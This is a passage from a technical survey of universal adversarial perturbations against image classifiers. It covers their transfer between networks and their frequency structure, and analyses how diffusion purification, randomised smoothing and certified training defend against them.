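In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) also treat UAPs as features but don't use the geometry. They fed VGG-19 a photograph, a pattern, and the sum of the two, and compared the three lists of 1,000 scores. The pattern dominates if the scores for the sum correlate more closely with those for the pattern than with those for the photograph.

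The first test of this measure used the sums of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's scores. The second test added a UAP aimed at the label "sea lion" to a photograph. The scores for the sum followed the UAP's scores, and their correlation with the photograph's scores was close to zero. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, was added instead, that correlation was 0.91. The paper concludes that the UAP contains the features and the photograph acts as noise, the reverse of the usual view.

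If so, it should hardly matter which photographs an attacker trains on. Patterns computed on two unrelated photograph collections, Pascal VOC and Places365, made VGG-16 assign the chosen label to 74.7% and 73.4% of ImageNet photographs, averaged over eight labels. Training on ImageNet's own photographs worked only marginally better. Training on plain white images or Gaussian noise worked less well, so photographs must supply something that noise does not, perhaps natural structures that the pattern has to overpower. The dominance was also weaker for untargeted UAPs, and the main correlation plots all use a single photograph.

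By contrast, an image-specific perturbation on its own produced scores that bore little relation to those of the attacked image. The original photograph's scores influenced the attacked image's scores more than the perturbation's did, even though the model labeled the attacked image wrongly. Zhang, Benz and colleagues infer that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image.

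That fits poorly with a well-known 2019 account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial perturbations exploit "non-robust features", properties of an image that help to predict its label but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they perturbed each training image towards a randomly chosen class and relabelled it as that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images still classified ordinary images fairly well, so the perturbations must have carried useful information about the classes.

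Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with UAPs in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They used ten broad classes built from ImageNet, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Training on image-specific perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, while training on UAPs gave 23.2%. When they trained on perturbations that each had to work on a group of images, accuracy was 57.1% for groups of 2, 34.3% for groups of 16 and 19.1% for groups of 256. Restricting a UAP to images from one narrow class raised accuracy only from 23.2% to 27.1%.

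The UAPs in this experiment looked more like their target class than the image-specific perturbations did. When Park and colleagues cut random squares out of a pattern and tested each one separately, the most effective squares showed recognisable parts such as a bird's head. UAPs also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, while image-specific perturbations dropped to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. Yet a new network learned less from UAPs than from image-specific perturbations, even though UAPs make more sense to people. Part of the difference may arise because a training set that repeats the same patterns has less variety than one with a fresh perturbation on every image.

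The two results seem less contradictory given that the tests measure different things. The correlation test measures how strongly a pattern affects the network the attacker computed it for, while the retraining test measures whether the pattern contains anything useful to a different network. A UAP could have a dominant effect on the first network but contain little that is useful to another, in which case its targeted effect should transfer badly.

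### From one network to another

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a UAP on each of six ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10/255, and tested each UAP on the other five networks. The table lists fooling ratios in per cent, with a column for each network used to compute a UAP and a row for each network attacked.

| Network attacked | VGG-19 pattern | VGG-16 pattern | ResNet-152 pattern | CaffeNet pattern | VGG-F pattern | GoogLeNet pattern |
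|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 73.1 | 45.5 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 39.8 |
| VGG-16 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 45.5 |
| CaffeNet | 57.2 | 55.8 | 46.3 | 93.3 | 71.8 | 43.8 |
| VGG-F | 64.0 | 63.4 | 46.3 | 74.0 | 93.7 | 46.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.6 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 78.9 |

The pattern from VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of labels on every other network, while the one from GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2%. Patterns transfer best between networks with similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

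The 2017 analysis attributes transfer to directions along which the decision boundaries of different networks curve in the same way. It found a clear overlap between these directions in LeNet and in another CIFAR-10 network, and most directions computed on CaffeNet were curved the same way on VGG-16. Overlap can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same whichever of two networks the pattern comes from, while transfer rates can differ. VGG-19's pattern changed 53.6% of GoogLeNet's labels, but GoogLeNet's pattern changed only 39.8% of VGG-19's.

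Making a second network give images a chosen label is much harder than making it misclassify them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed patterns on five networks to make images be classified as "sea lion". The VGG-19 pattern made VGG-16 label 44.5% of photographs as sea lions, and the VGG-16 pattern made VGG-19 do so for 13.7%. For every other pair of different networks, the targeted success rate was at most 1.63%, though the patterns still left between 34.9% and 60.4% of photographs misclassified. Their figure counts all misclassified images, so it may include some that the second network got wrong without the pattern. Park and colleagues also found that targeted UAPs transferred worse than image-specific perturbations, even to a second copy of the same network trained from a different random start.

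A class-shaped feature therefore seems largely specific to the network on which the attacker computed it, and it mostly disrupts other networks. This makes UnivIntruder's targeted success on unfamiliar classifiers more notable, even allowing for its much larger budget.

Another way to improve transfer is to compute the pattern on many networks. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) use a pool of up to 64 CLIP image encoders. For each encoder, they try to make the vector for a perturbed image as different as possible from the vector for the clean one. Running all 64 at every step would take a lot of compute, so they run 16 at a time. They favour encoders that the current pattern fools least, but also give some preference to those they have seldom tried.

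They tested the result at a budget of 12/255 on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool. Their success rate is the share of the original performance that the attack destroys, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Averaged over eight image collections, one pattern reached 75.6%, against 51.6% for the best earlier method. With the same objective, a single surrogate gave 48.4%, 16 gave 69.2%, 32 gave 73.6% and 64 gave 75.6%, so the gains were shrinking. Choosing the encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%, which suggests that the variety of surrogates matters more than how they are selected.

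The pattern also lowered the scores of models that combine an image encoder with a language model, but by varying amounts. On descriptions of COCO photographs, it cut BLIP2's score by 64.1% but MiniGPT-4's by only 28.6%. On one set of questions about images, it cut MiniGPT-4's score by just 4.0%, less than an older UAP did.

Transfer also depends on the encoder's architecture. Patterns computed on convolutional encoders transferred poorly to vision transformers, while transfer in the other direction worked better. Training data affects how the patterns look. Many of the untargeted patterns showed building-like shapes and fragments of pseudo-text, and those computed on encoders trained on satellite and aerial images resembled such images. An encoder may still match a pattern to something other than what people see in it. Huang and colleagues report that CLIP encoders associated some of the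 building-like patterns with cheese.

### Waves, textures and frequency

Some UAPs may exploit convolution itself, which would explain the weak transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) develop this idea in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions*. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole image. If its input is a regular wave of light and dark stripes, its output is a stronger or weaker wave of the same frequency. This holds exactly when the image wraps around at its edges. A stack of such layers with nothing non-linear in between therefore amplifies one frequency the most, so it is most sensitive to a single wave. This is still true with normalisation or skip connections, but if some layers shrink the image, the stack is most sensitive to a mixture of a few waves.

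Real networks have non-linear steps, so this suggests that the effect may exist but doesn't prove it. Tsuzuku and Sato tested for it by adding the same wave to every image and searching for the frequency that changed the most labels. The search has to find only two whole numbers, and it uses only the network's predicted labels. Across various network designs, a single wave changed about 40% of labels at a budget of 10/255 and about 70% at 20/255. Computed UAPs change far more labels at the smaller budget, so simple waves explain much, but far from all, of the vulnerability.

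Textures from computer graphics have a similar effect. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried Perlin noise, which film-makers use for natural-looking surfaces, and Gabor noise, which scatters small striped blobs over the image. Each has only a few parameters. Randomly chosen patterns fooled the ImageNet classifiers on more than half the photographs on average, and the best single pattern fooled one model on up to 90%. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports even stronger results with other noise functions.

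Co and colleagues suggest that networks are sensitive to an accumulation of low-level features that belong to no particular class. This seems to contradict the view of UAPs as class features, but one of their examples suggests that the two views can be reconciled. When procedural noise was added to an image of a tabby cat, the network labelled it "shower curtain", and "quilt" was also among the top five labels. Some ImageNet classes are little more than textures, so a generic texture can serve as a feature of one of them. That would also fit the dominant labels, although none of these papers tests the connection directly.

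Tsuzuku and Sato found that networks were most sensitive to waves of middle frequency, between the coarsest and the finest. They add that adversarial perturbations don't necessarily consist of high frequencies, contrary to the assumption behind some defences that compress the image. Their map shows which waves disturb a network, but not how a computed UAP distributes its energy over the frequencies. However, the bird heads and building-like shapes also suggest that UAPs contain lower frequencies, since structures that large can't consist of pixel-by-pixel detail alone. A filter that removed only the finest detail would probably leave much of such a pattern in place.

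## What theory says noise and denoising do to a fixed pattern

A diffusion purifier begins by treating a photograph and the pattern on it in exactly the same way. Nie and colleagues describe DiffPure's noising step as a continuous process, but a single formula gives its result at the chosen level $t^*$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=\exp\Big(-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds\Big).$$

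Here $x_a$ is the incoming image, with pixel values rescaled to $[-1, 1]$, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The schedule $\beta(s)$ sets how fast noise is added. It rises linearly, and the calculations below assume the customary end values of 0.1 and 20. The factor $\alpha$ is the share of the image's power that remains. It is 0.90 at $t^*=0.1$, a setting for CIFAR-10, and 0.79 at $t^*=0.15$, the setting for ImageNet. If an attacker has added a pattern $v$ to a photograph $x$, then $x_a=x+v$, and both are multiplied by $\sqrt\alpha$. The pattern keeps 95% of its amplitude at the CIFAR-10 setting and 89% at the ImageNet setting.

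The denoising step runs backwards from $t^*$ to 0 and follows the equation

$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x+2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\;d\bar w .$$

The function $s_\theta$ is the score, which points in the direction in which images with that amount of noise become more common. The purifier gets it from the network that predicts the noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise at every step. Nie and colleagues use steps of 0.001, so the purifier takes 100 steps from $t^*=0.1$ and 150 from $t^*=0.15$. Neither equation has a term for the attack. If the pattern disappears, it is because the score points away from features that photographs rarely contain.

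### Two theorems about DiffPure

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first compares the distribution of clean images, $p$, with that of attacked images, $q$, as both receive more noise. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily one can tell samples from two distributions apart and is zero only if the distributions are identical. For DiffPure's noise process, they prove that

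$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\,D_F(p_t\|q_t)\le 0,$$

where $D_F$ is the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. Clean and attacked images therefore become steadily harder to tell apart.

The theorem doesn't establish how close the two distributions are at the $t^*$ that DiffPure uses, which would require knowing $D_F$ at every time up to $t^*$. It also isn't specific to attacks. It would hold equally well if $p$ were photographs of cats and $q$ photographs of dogs, and a purifier that made those indistinguishable would be useless. Because the theorem compares whole distributions, it doesn't show whether a particular photograph of a cat still shows a cat after purification.

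Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether closer distributions are associated with greater robustness in practice. They measured closeness with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a standard network extracts from two sets of images. Purification brought the attacked images closer to the clean ones by this measure, but across purification methods and noise levels, a smaller distance did not consistently correspond to greater robustness.

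The second theorem is about individual images. Write $\hat x$ for the purified image, $d$ for the number of pixel values and $\gamma$ for half the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$. If the score's length never exceeds $\tfrac12 C_s$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|v\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s,\qquad C_\delta=\sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{d\ln\tfrac1\delta}+4\ln\tfrac1\delta}\,.$$

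The first term is the length of the perturbation, and the other two grow with $t^*$. The bound is therefore smallest at $t^*=0$, where the purifier does nothing and the distance is exactly $\|v\|$. This means the bound can be used to show that a purifier does limited damage, but not that it removes any of the perturbation.

The bound allows large damage. On CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$, a pattern that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has length 3.5 on the −1 to 1 scale. With $\delta=0.05$, the second term alone is 27.5. On ImageNet at $t^*=0.15$ and 10/255, the pattern has length 35 and the second term is 327. (These figures follow from the formula and are not in the paper.) The third term adds to this, and nobody knows its constant $C_s$ for a real network. Liu and Wei found by measurement that purified images do end up farther from the clean originals than the attacked images were.

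Nie and colleagues use the theorems to argue for adding enough noise to cover the perturbation but not so much that the content is lost. This seems a reasonable guide to choosing $t^*$, but neither theorem establishes whether a suitable noise level exists for a given pattern.

### How much of the pattern the noise hides

A simple calculation shows how far the noise gets by itself. Dividing $x(t^*)$ by $\sqrt\alpha$ restores the photograph to its original strength:

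$$\frac{x(t^*)}{\sqrt\alpha}=x+v+\sigma\epsilon,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Apart from the change of scale, DiffPure's first step only adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the attacked photograph. At $t^*=0.1$, $\sigma$ is 0.34. A pattern at 8/255 shifts each pixel value by 0.063 on the same scale, or about $0.18\sigma$, which is too little to detect from a single pixel value.

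The picture changes if one uses all the pixel values together. Consider a detector that knows the pattern and the photograph. It subtracts the photograph, multiplies every remaining value by the pattern's value at that place, and adds up the products. As in the linear classifier, the matched contributions add up while the random ones mostly cancel, so the pattern stands out from the noise by

$$\frac{\|v\|}{\sigma}=0.18\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 10$$

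standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between "pattern" and "no pattern", such a detector would make fewer than one error in a million.

| | CIFAR-10, $t^*=0.1$ | ImageNet at 256 pixels, $t^*=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, at full strength everywhere | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| Noise $\sigma$, on the −1 to 1 scale | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Pattern relative to noise, one pixel value | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Number of pixel values | 3,072 | 196,608 |
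| Pattern relative to noise, whole image | 10 | 67 |
| Noise level at which the last figure falls to 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The larger ImageNet photograph gets more noise than the CIFAR-10 one, but the pattern on it is easier to detect because the pattern covers 64 times as many pixel values. To reduce the detector's margin to one standard deviation, a defender would have to raise $t^*$ to 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on ImageNet. The noise's standard deviation would then be 1.7 times the full range of pixel values on CIFAR-10 and 17 times on ImageNet, which would leave little of either photograph.

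The detector's margin also gives the KL divergence in the first theorem for a single known photograph. After noising, this divergence is half the square of the margin, or about 52 on CIFAR-10 and 2,240 on ImageNet. For a whole collection of photographs it can't be higher, and it is probably much lower, because a detector that doesn't know the photograph may mistake some of its detail for the pattern. Still, a divergence can fall steadily from $t=0$ and remain far from zero at $t^*$.

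In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) analyse the same question one value at a time. They define two noisy values as interacting once the gap between their means is at most three standard deviations of one plus three of the other, or six when the noise is equal. DiffPure's type of process shrinks the image as it adds noise. For small gaps, they find that the noise level at which values start to interact in this process is proportional to the square of the gap. In a process that adds noise without shrinking the image, it is proportional to the gap itself. They conclude that two inputs become indistinguishable too quickly under DiffPure's process and recommend the other type.

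For one pixel value changed by 8/255, their criterion is met at a noise level of about $t^*=0.001$, a hundredth of the CIFAR-10 setting. The whole pattern doesn't meet it even at $t^*=0.1$, where the pattern's length is 10 standard deviations of the noise. Results for single pixel values therefore greatly overstate how effective noise is against a whole pattern.

The noise still matters. *Purify++* describes an extreme case in which both the noising and the denoising follow a deterministic equation. The denoising then exactly reverses the noising, so the purifier returns the attacked image unchanged. Random noise makes the input ambiguous, and the denoiser has to resolve the ambiguity using what it learned about photographs in training.

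### Which parts of the pattern the denoiser keeps

The effect of that knowledge can be calculated exactly if photographs follow a Gaussian distribution. Nie and colleagues solve this case for a single number in an appendix, to check their gradient code, and their result also applies to each spatial frequency of an image.

Take one frequency, and suppose that its strength $X$ varies from photograph to photograph with mean $m$ and variance $S$. Call $S$ the image power at that frequency. The pattern contributes a fixed amount $V$. After noising, the purifier has

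$$Y=\sqrt\alpha\,(X+V)+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;E,$$

where $E$ is random with variance 1. The denoiser knows $m$, $S$ and $\alpha$ but doesn't know about $V$. Its best estimate of $X$ is a compromise between the mean and the observation:

$$\hat X=m+\frac{\sqrt\alpha\,S}{\alpha S+1-\alpha}\,\big(Y-\sqrt\alpha\,m\big).$$

Substituting $Y$ shows what happens to the pattern. It comes out as $gV$, with

$$g=\frac{\alpha S}{\alpha S+1-\alpha}=\frac{S}{S+\sigma^2}.$$

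The factor $g$ is close to 1 where photographs have much more power than the noise, so the pattern passes almost unchanged, and close to 0 where they have much less, so the pattern nearly vanishes. DiffPure draws one image at random from those that could have produced the noisy one, instead of outputting the best estimate. This adds random detail, but the pattern still comes out as $gV$ on average.

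The table uses the formula to calculate the share of a striped pattern's amplitude that survives. The formula requires the power of photographs at each frequency, which falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. The calculation assumes an exact inverse-square law and a pixel standard deviation of a quarter of the full range, and it treats the colour channels separately.

| Width of one light-dark cycle | CIFAR-10, $t^*=0.1$ | ImageNet at 256 pixels, $t^*=0.15$ |
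|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 29% | 10% |
| 3 pixels | 48% | 20% |
| 6 pixels | 79% | 50% |
| 12 pixels | 94% | 80% |
| 24 pixels | 98% | 94% |

A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel loses nine tenths of its strength on ImageNet, while broad stripes lose almost nothing. This matters for UAPs with large structures such as bird heads. Tsuzuku and Sato also found that networks are most sensitive to mid-frequency waves, which a Gaussian purifier would only partly weaken.

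The same factor $g$ multiplies $X-m$, the photograph's difference from the average. At any one frequency, a Gaussian denoiser therefore weakens the pattern and the real detail by the same proportion, and the random detail that replaces what was lost is unrelated to the original scene. A classifier that relies on fine texture would lose that texture along with the pattern.

Real denoisers know a lot more about photographs than their power at each frequency. For any distribution of images, a denoiser that outputs the best average estimate responds to a weak pattern by changing its output by

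$$\Delta\hat x\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(x\mid x(t^*)\big)\,v .$$

This is a standard identity for Gaussian noise, and it reduces to $gV$ in the case above. The covariance measures how much the photographs that could have produced the noisy image differ from one another. In a patch of clear sky they hardly differ, because almost none of them has stripes there, so a good denoiser would remove even the broad stripes that the Gaussian formula would let through. In foliage, many different details are plausible, so more of the pattern can survive.

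The response can also be larger than the pattern. If the noisy image could equally well have come from either of two very different pictures, the covariance along the line between them exceeds $\sigma^2$, and a small change in the input along that line moves the estimate towards one of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe purification errors in which denoising produces a clean picture of something else, and these errors are most likely in this situation. A pattern with faint features of another class might cause more of them without being visible in the output.

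Liu and Wei reach a similar conclusion from the score. They find that the purifier pulls neighbouring images together when its random numbers are held fixed, and they attribute this to converging scores. The contraction mainly affects changes that lead away from natural images, while changes from one natural image to another largely survive. Whether purification removes a UAP should then depend on how much the pattern looks like something a photograph could contain. The theory doesn't establish how closely UAPs resemble such content, and the identity holds only for weak patterns, whereas a full-strength UAP has a large norm compared with $\sigma$, so the effect of purification on UAPs has to be measured.

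### A guarantee from voting

There is one way to get a proof out of noise. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many noisy copies of an image, has an ordinary classifier label each one, and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how far an attacker would have to move the image to change the outcome of the vote. Suppose that the leading label wins at least a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies and every other label at most $p_B$. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

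$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius is 0.64. From here on, lengths and $\sigma$ refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual in this literature.

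The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, which may even be random. Nor does it matter how the attacker found the perturbation or how much they know about the defence. It therefore covers every UAP shorter than $R$, including one computed with full knowledge of the purifier. The certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of images that the vote labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least $r$. No UAP shorter than $r$ can push robust accuracy below that share. (The defender can only estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which more copies can reduce.)

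The proof looks for the classifier that would do worst under a given perturbation $\delta$ while still giving the right label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy clean copies. This turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$, which is essentially the detector from the earlier calculation. On noisy copies of the attacked image it gives the right label with probability

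$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and with two labels the vote stands as long as this exceeds one half. When $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ is 67, as in the ImageNet example, no realistic $p_A$ is high enough.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a radius larger than $R$. For any perturbation longer than $R$, some classifier has the same vote shares on the clean image and changes its answer on the attacked one. The requirement that a UAP work on many images doesn't seem to extend the radius by itself, because one pattern can move a whole class of images across a linear classifier's boundary together.

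### Smoothing with a diffusion model

Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifiers to cope with noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. For a chosen $\sigma$, converted to the diffusion model's pixel scale, they used $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ to find the diffusion timestep whose noise level matches. They then denoised each noisy copy, classified it and took the vote. For ImageNet, they used a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

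The table compares their certified accuracy on ImageNet with the earlier method's. The last column shows how much each pixel value would change if a pattern with length equal to the radius changed all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph equally.

| Radius | Smoothing with a specially trained classifier (2019) | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (2022) | Equal change to every pixel value |
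|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 0.7/255 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% | 1.0/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 2.0/255 |

A UAP with the usual budget of 10/255 can have a length of up to $10/255\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx15$, five times the largest radius in the table. At 32/255, the budget of UnivIntruder, the length can reach 49. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited their patterns to a length of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 7.8 on the 0 to 1 scale used here, which is also well above the largest radius. The image-specific perturbations in Jetley and colleagues' resizing test averaged only 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.25. So the certificates cover perturbations that only just cross a boundary, but not the UAPs used in the literature. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, where a budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.7 and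 Carlini and colleagues certify 32.1% of the images at radius 1.0 without retraining.

More copies would hardly increase the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies of an image receive the same label, a defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above 0.9993, which gives a radius of $3.2\sigma$. With 100,000 copies the limit is $3.8\sigma$. DiffPure's setting for ImageNet corresponds to $\sigma=0.26$ on this scale, so a vote over 10,000 copies at that noise level can't certify a radius above about 0.8. Certifying a radius of 15 with the same number of copies would require a $\sigma$ of about 4.7, nearly five times the full range of pixel values.

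A perturbation larger than an image's certified radius may still fail to change the classification. The certificate allows for the worst classifier with the given vote shares, and real classifiers are probably not the worst case for every pattern. The theorem therefore can't determine whether a UAP of length 15 succeeds.

Carlini and colleagues also run the diffusion model only once and take its direct estimate of the clean image, whereas DiffPure removes the noise in many small steps and adds a little new noise at each one. At high noise levels, the stepwise method produced sharp images with invented details and sometimes different content. The single estimate was blurry but mostly faithful, and classifiers recognised it more often. Carlini and colleagues argue that each addition of noise destroys information about the original, and that the stepwise method leaves part of the classification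 to the denoiser.

The fresh noise seems to matter more than the number of steps. A stepwise method without fresh noise did better than the single estimate in every reported CIFAR-10 comparison. At $\sigma=1.0$, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised clean images from 35.8% to 53.8%, and another's from 50.8% to 54.0%.

Another of their experiments shows that classification accuracy depends heavily on how the denoiser was trained. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a different range of noise strengths. On clean images with noise added at $\sigma=0.5$ and then removed, a classifier's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that strength and 72.3% with one trained on the full range, from almost no noise to almost pure noise. Learning about photographs at every scale apparently improves a denoiser's estimates even at a single noise level, which fits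 the view that removing a pattern depends on what the denoiser has learned about photographs.

Even so, clean accuracy falls as $\sigma$ rises. On ImageNet it was 82.8% at $\sigma=0.25$, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that content invented by the denoiser causes this drop, which would also explain why their lead over earlier methods disappears at large radii. At radius 3.0, the best earlier method certified 23.4% of the images and theirs certified 13.1%.

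Later work tries to reduce this loss by adapting the classifier. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to filter out denoised images whose content has changed, and fine-tunes the classifier on the rest. Carlini and colleagues had already found that training on denoised images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%. But such a defence is no longer model-agnostic, and better accuracy on denoised images can increase the certified radii only up to a limit set by $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies.

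### Proofs for one shared perturbation

Certifying each image separately is stricter than defending against a UAP requires, because it lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each image. Suppose one pattern fools the classifier only on photograph A, another fools it only on photograph B, and no pattern fools it on both. Image-by-image certification then guarantees nothing, since either photograph can be misclassified. But a single shared pattern can fool the classifier on only one of them, so its accuracy against UAPs is at least one half. A verifier that takes into account that the pattern is shared can therefore prove a higher accuracy.

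*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method for certifying a network's robustness to a perturbation shared across images. The method replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear upper and lower bounds, then uses integer programming to search for the shared perturbation that could cause the most errors on a batch of images under those bounds. Because the bounds are conservative, the true number of errors can't exceed the number it calculates. The method also extends the guarantee from a random batch to the whole population of images, with a margin of error. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) likewise computes worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation, for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

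Training can also make such proofs succeed more often. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) observe that a universal perturbation has to fool the network on at least two images. Their method, CITRUS, therefore trains the network on each image using adversarial perturbations computed for the other images in the batch, and leaves out the image's own worst perturbation. It adds each perturbation to the image, draws a small box around the result, and calculates the range of scores the network could produce for any image inside the box. Training raises the lowest possible score for the right label relative to the highest possible scores for the others.

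This makes the training less restrictive, and Xu and Singh report up to 10.3% higher accuracy on clean images than earlier certified training. They also compared CITRUS with adversarial training against UAPs, which doesn't provide a robustness guarantee. They could certify 35.62% accuracy under any UAP within the budget for CITRUS, compared with 1.51% for adversarial training. The adversarially trained network may still resist many UAPs, but the verifier can't prove it.

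For purifiers, these methods so far mainly suggest that better guarantees against UAPs are possible in principle. CITRUS works on networks with linear layers and simple thresholds, and it trains the classifier itself. The ImageNet denoiser that Carlini and colleagues used has 552 million parameters and receives random noise, and DiffPure runs a network of this kind 150 times in a row. The bounds lose precision with every layer, so they would probably become too loose to prove anything long before the last step.

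## Tests with perturbations made before the purifier was added

Researchers have measured how much of a full-strength UAP gets through a purifier, because theory does not settle the question. In the usual test, they compute the UAP on an undefended classifier, add it to test images, purify those images and classify them again.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) calls this a "non-adaptive transfer setting" and reports a typical example, though with image-specific perturbations. It used DiffPure at $t^*=0.15$ to purify 1,024 ImageNet photographs attacked with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a budget of 4/255. Both DiffPure and the paper's own purifier, EditorClean, substantially restored robustness. The paper concludes that diffusion purification neutralises adversarial perturbations across different threat models. That conclusion is too broad because the test included no adaptive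 attack, but the result is good evidence that DiffPure removes existing perturbations of this kind.

A bad result in such a test is more conclusive than a good one. If a purifier fails against a pattern that nobody designed to get past it, an attacker who knows about the purifier can use the same pattern.

### Label changes behind JPEG, NRP and DiffPure

Zhang and colleagues tested UAPs from three methods, each with a budget of 10/255, against three defences. The defences were JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to shrink image files; NRP, a network trained to make an attacked image resemble the clean one in its perceptual features; and DiffPure. The table lists average fooling ratios over five ImageNet classifiers, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The first row is for UAPs trained on 10,000 photographs.

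| Defence | SPGD | SGA | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% (86.1–96.3) | 94.5% (88.5–97.8) | 95.9% (92.9–98.4) |
| JPEG | 67.7% (42.6–91.9) | 78.6% (56.6–91.3) | 80.1% (53.7–93.0) |
| NRP | 49.4% (35.8–61.2) | 49.7% (36.5–61.8) | 50.9% (38.6–63.1) |
| DiffPure | 37.8% (36.0–39.7) | 37.8% (36.8–39.4) | 39.7% (38.5–41.0) |

The paper doesn't specify which network each pattern in the defence test came from. Each pattern probably came from the classifier it was tested on, because more than 90% of AlexNet's labels changed despite JPEG compression. Patterns from the other four networks changed at most 59.2% of AlexNet's labels, even without a defence.

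JPEG was the least effective at stopping the patterns, and its effect varied a lot between networks. With DM-UAP, it lowered the fooling ratio from 97.2% to 93.0% on AlexNet and from 92.9% to 53.7% on ResNet-152. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that JPEG barely alters clean images, so most of these label changes must come from patterns that survived compression.

DiffPure had the lowest fooling ratio in every column. Zhang and colleagues point out that DM-UAP still has the highest average fooling ratio against each defence. Its lead against DiffPure is only 1.9 points, though, and it isn't clear that the patterns cause much of the remaining fooling ratio of about 38%.

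### How much of this the purifier causes

Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't report the baseline label-change rate that would settle this, but other results give a rough minimum. ResNet-50 labels 76.13% of ImageNet photographs correctly, according to Xu and colleagues, and the original DiffPure paper reported 67.79% for the same type of network on purified clean photographs. Purification must therefore change at least about 8% of labels. The true rate is higher, because some label changes don't lower accuracy. The patterns would account for about 30 of the 38 points if the baseline were 8%, and for none if it were 38%.

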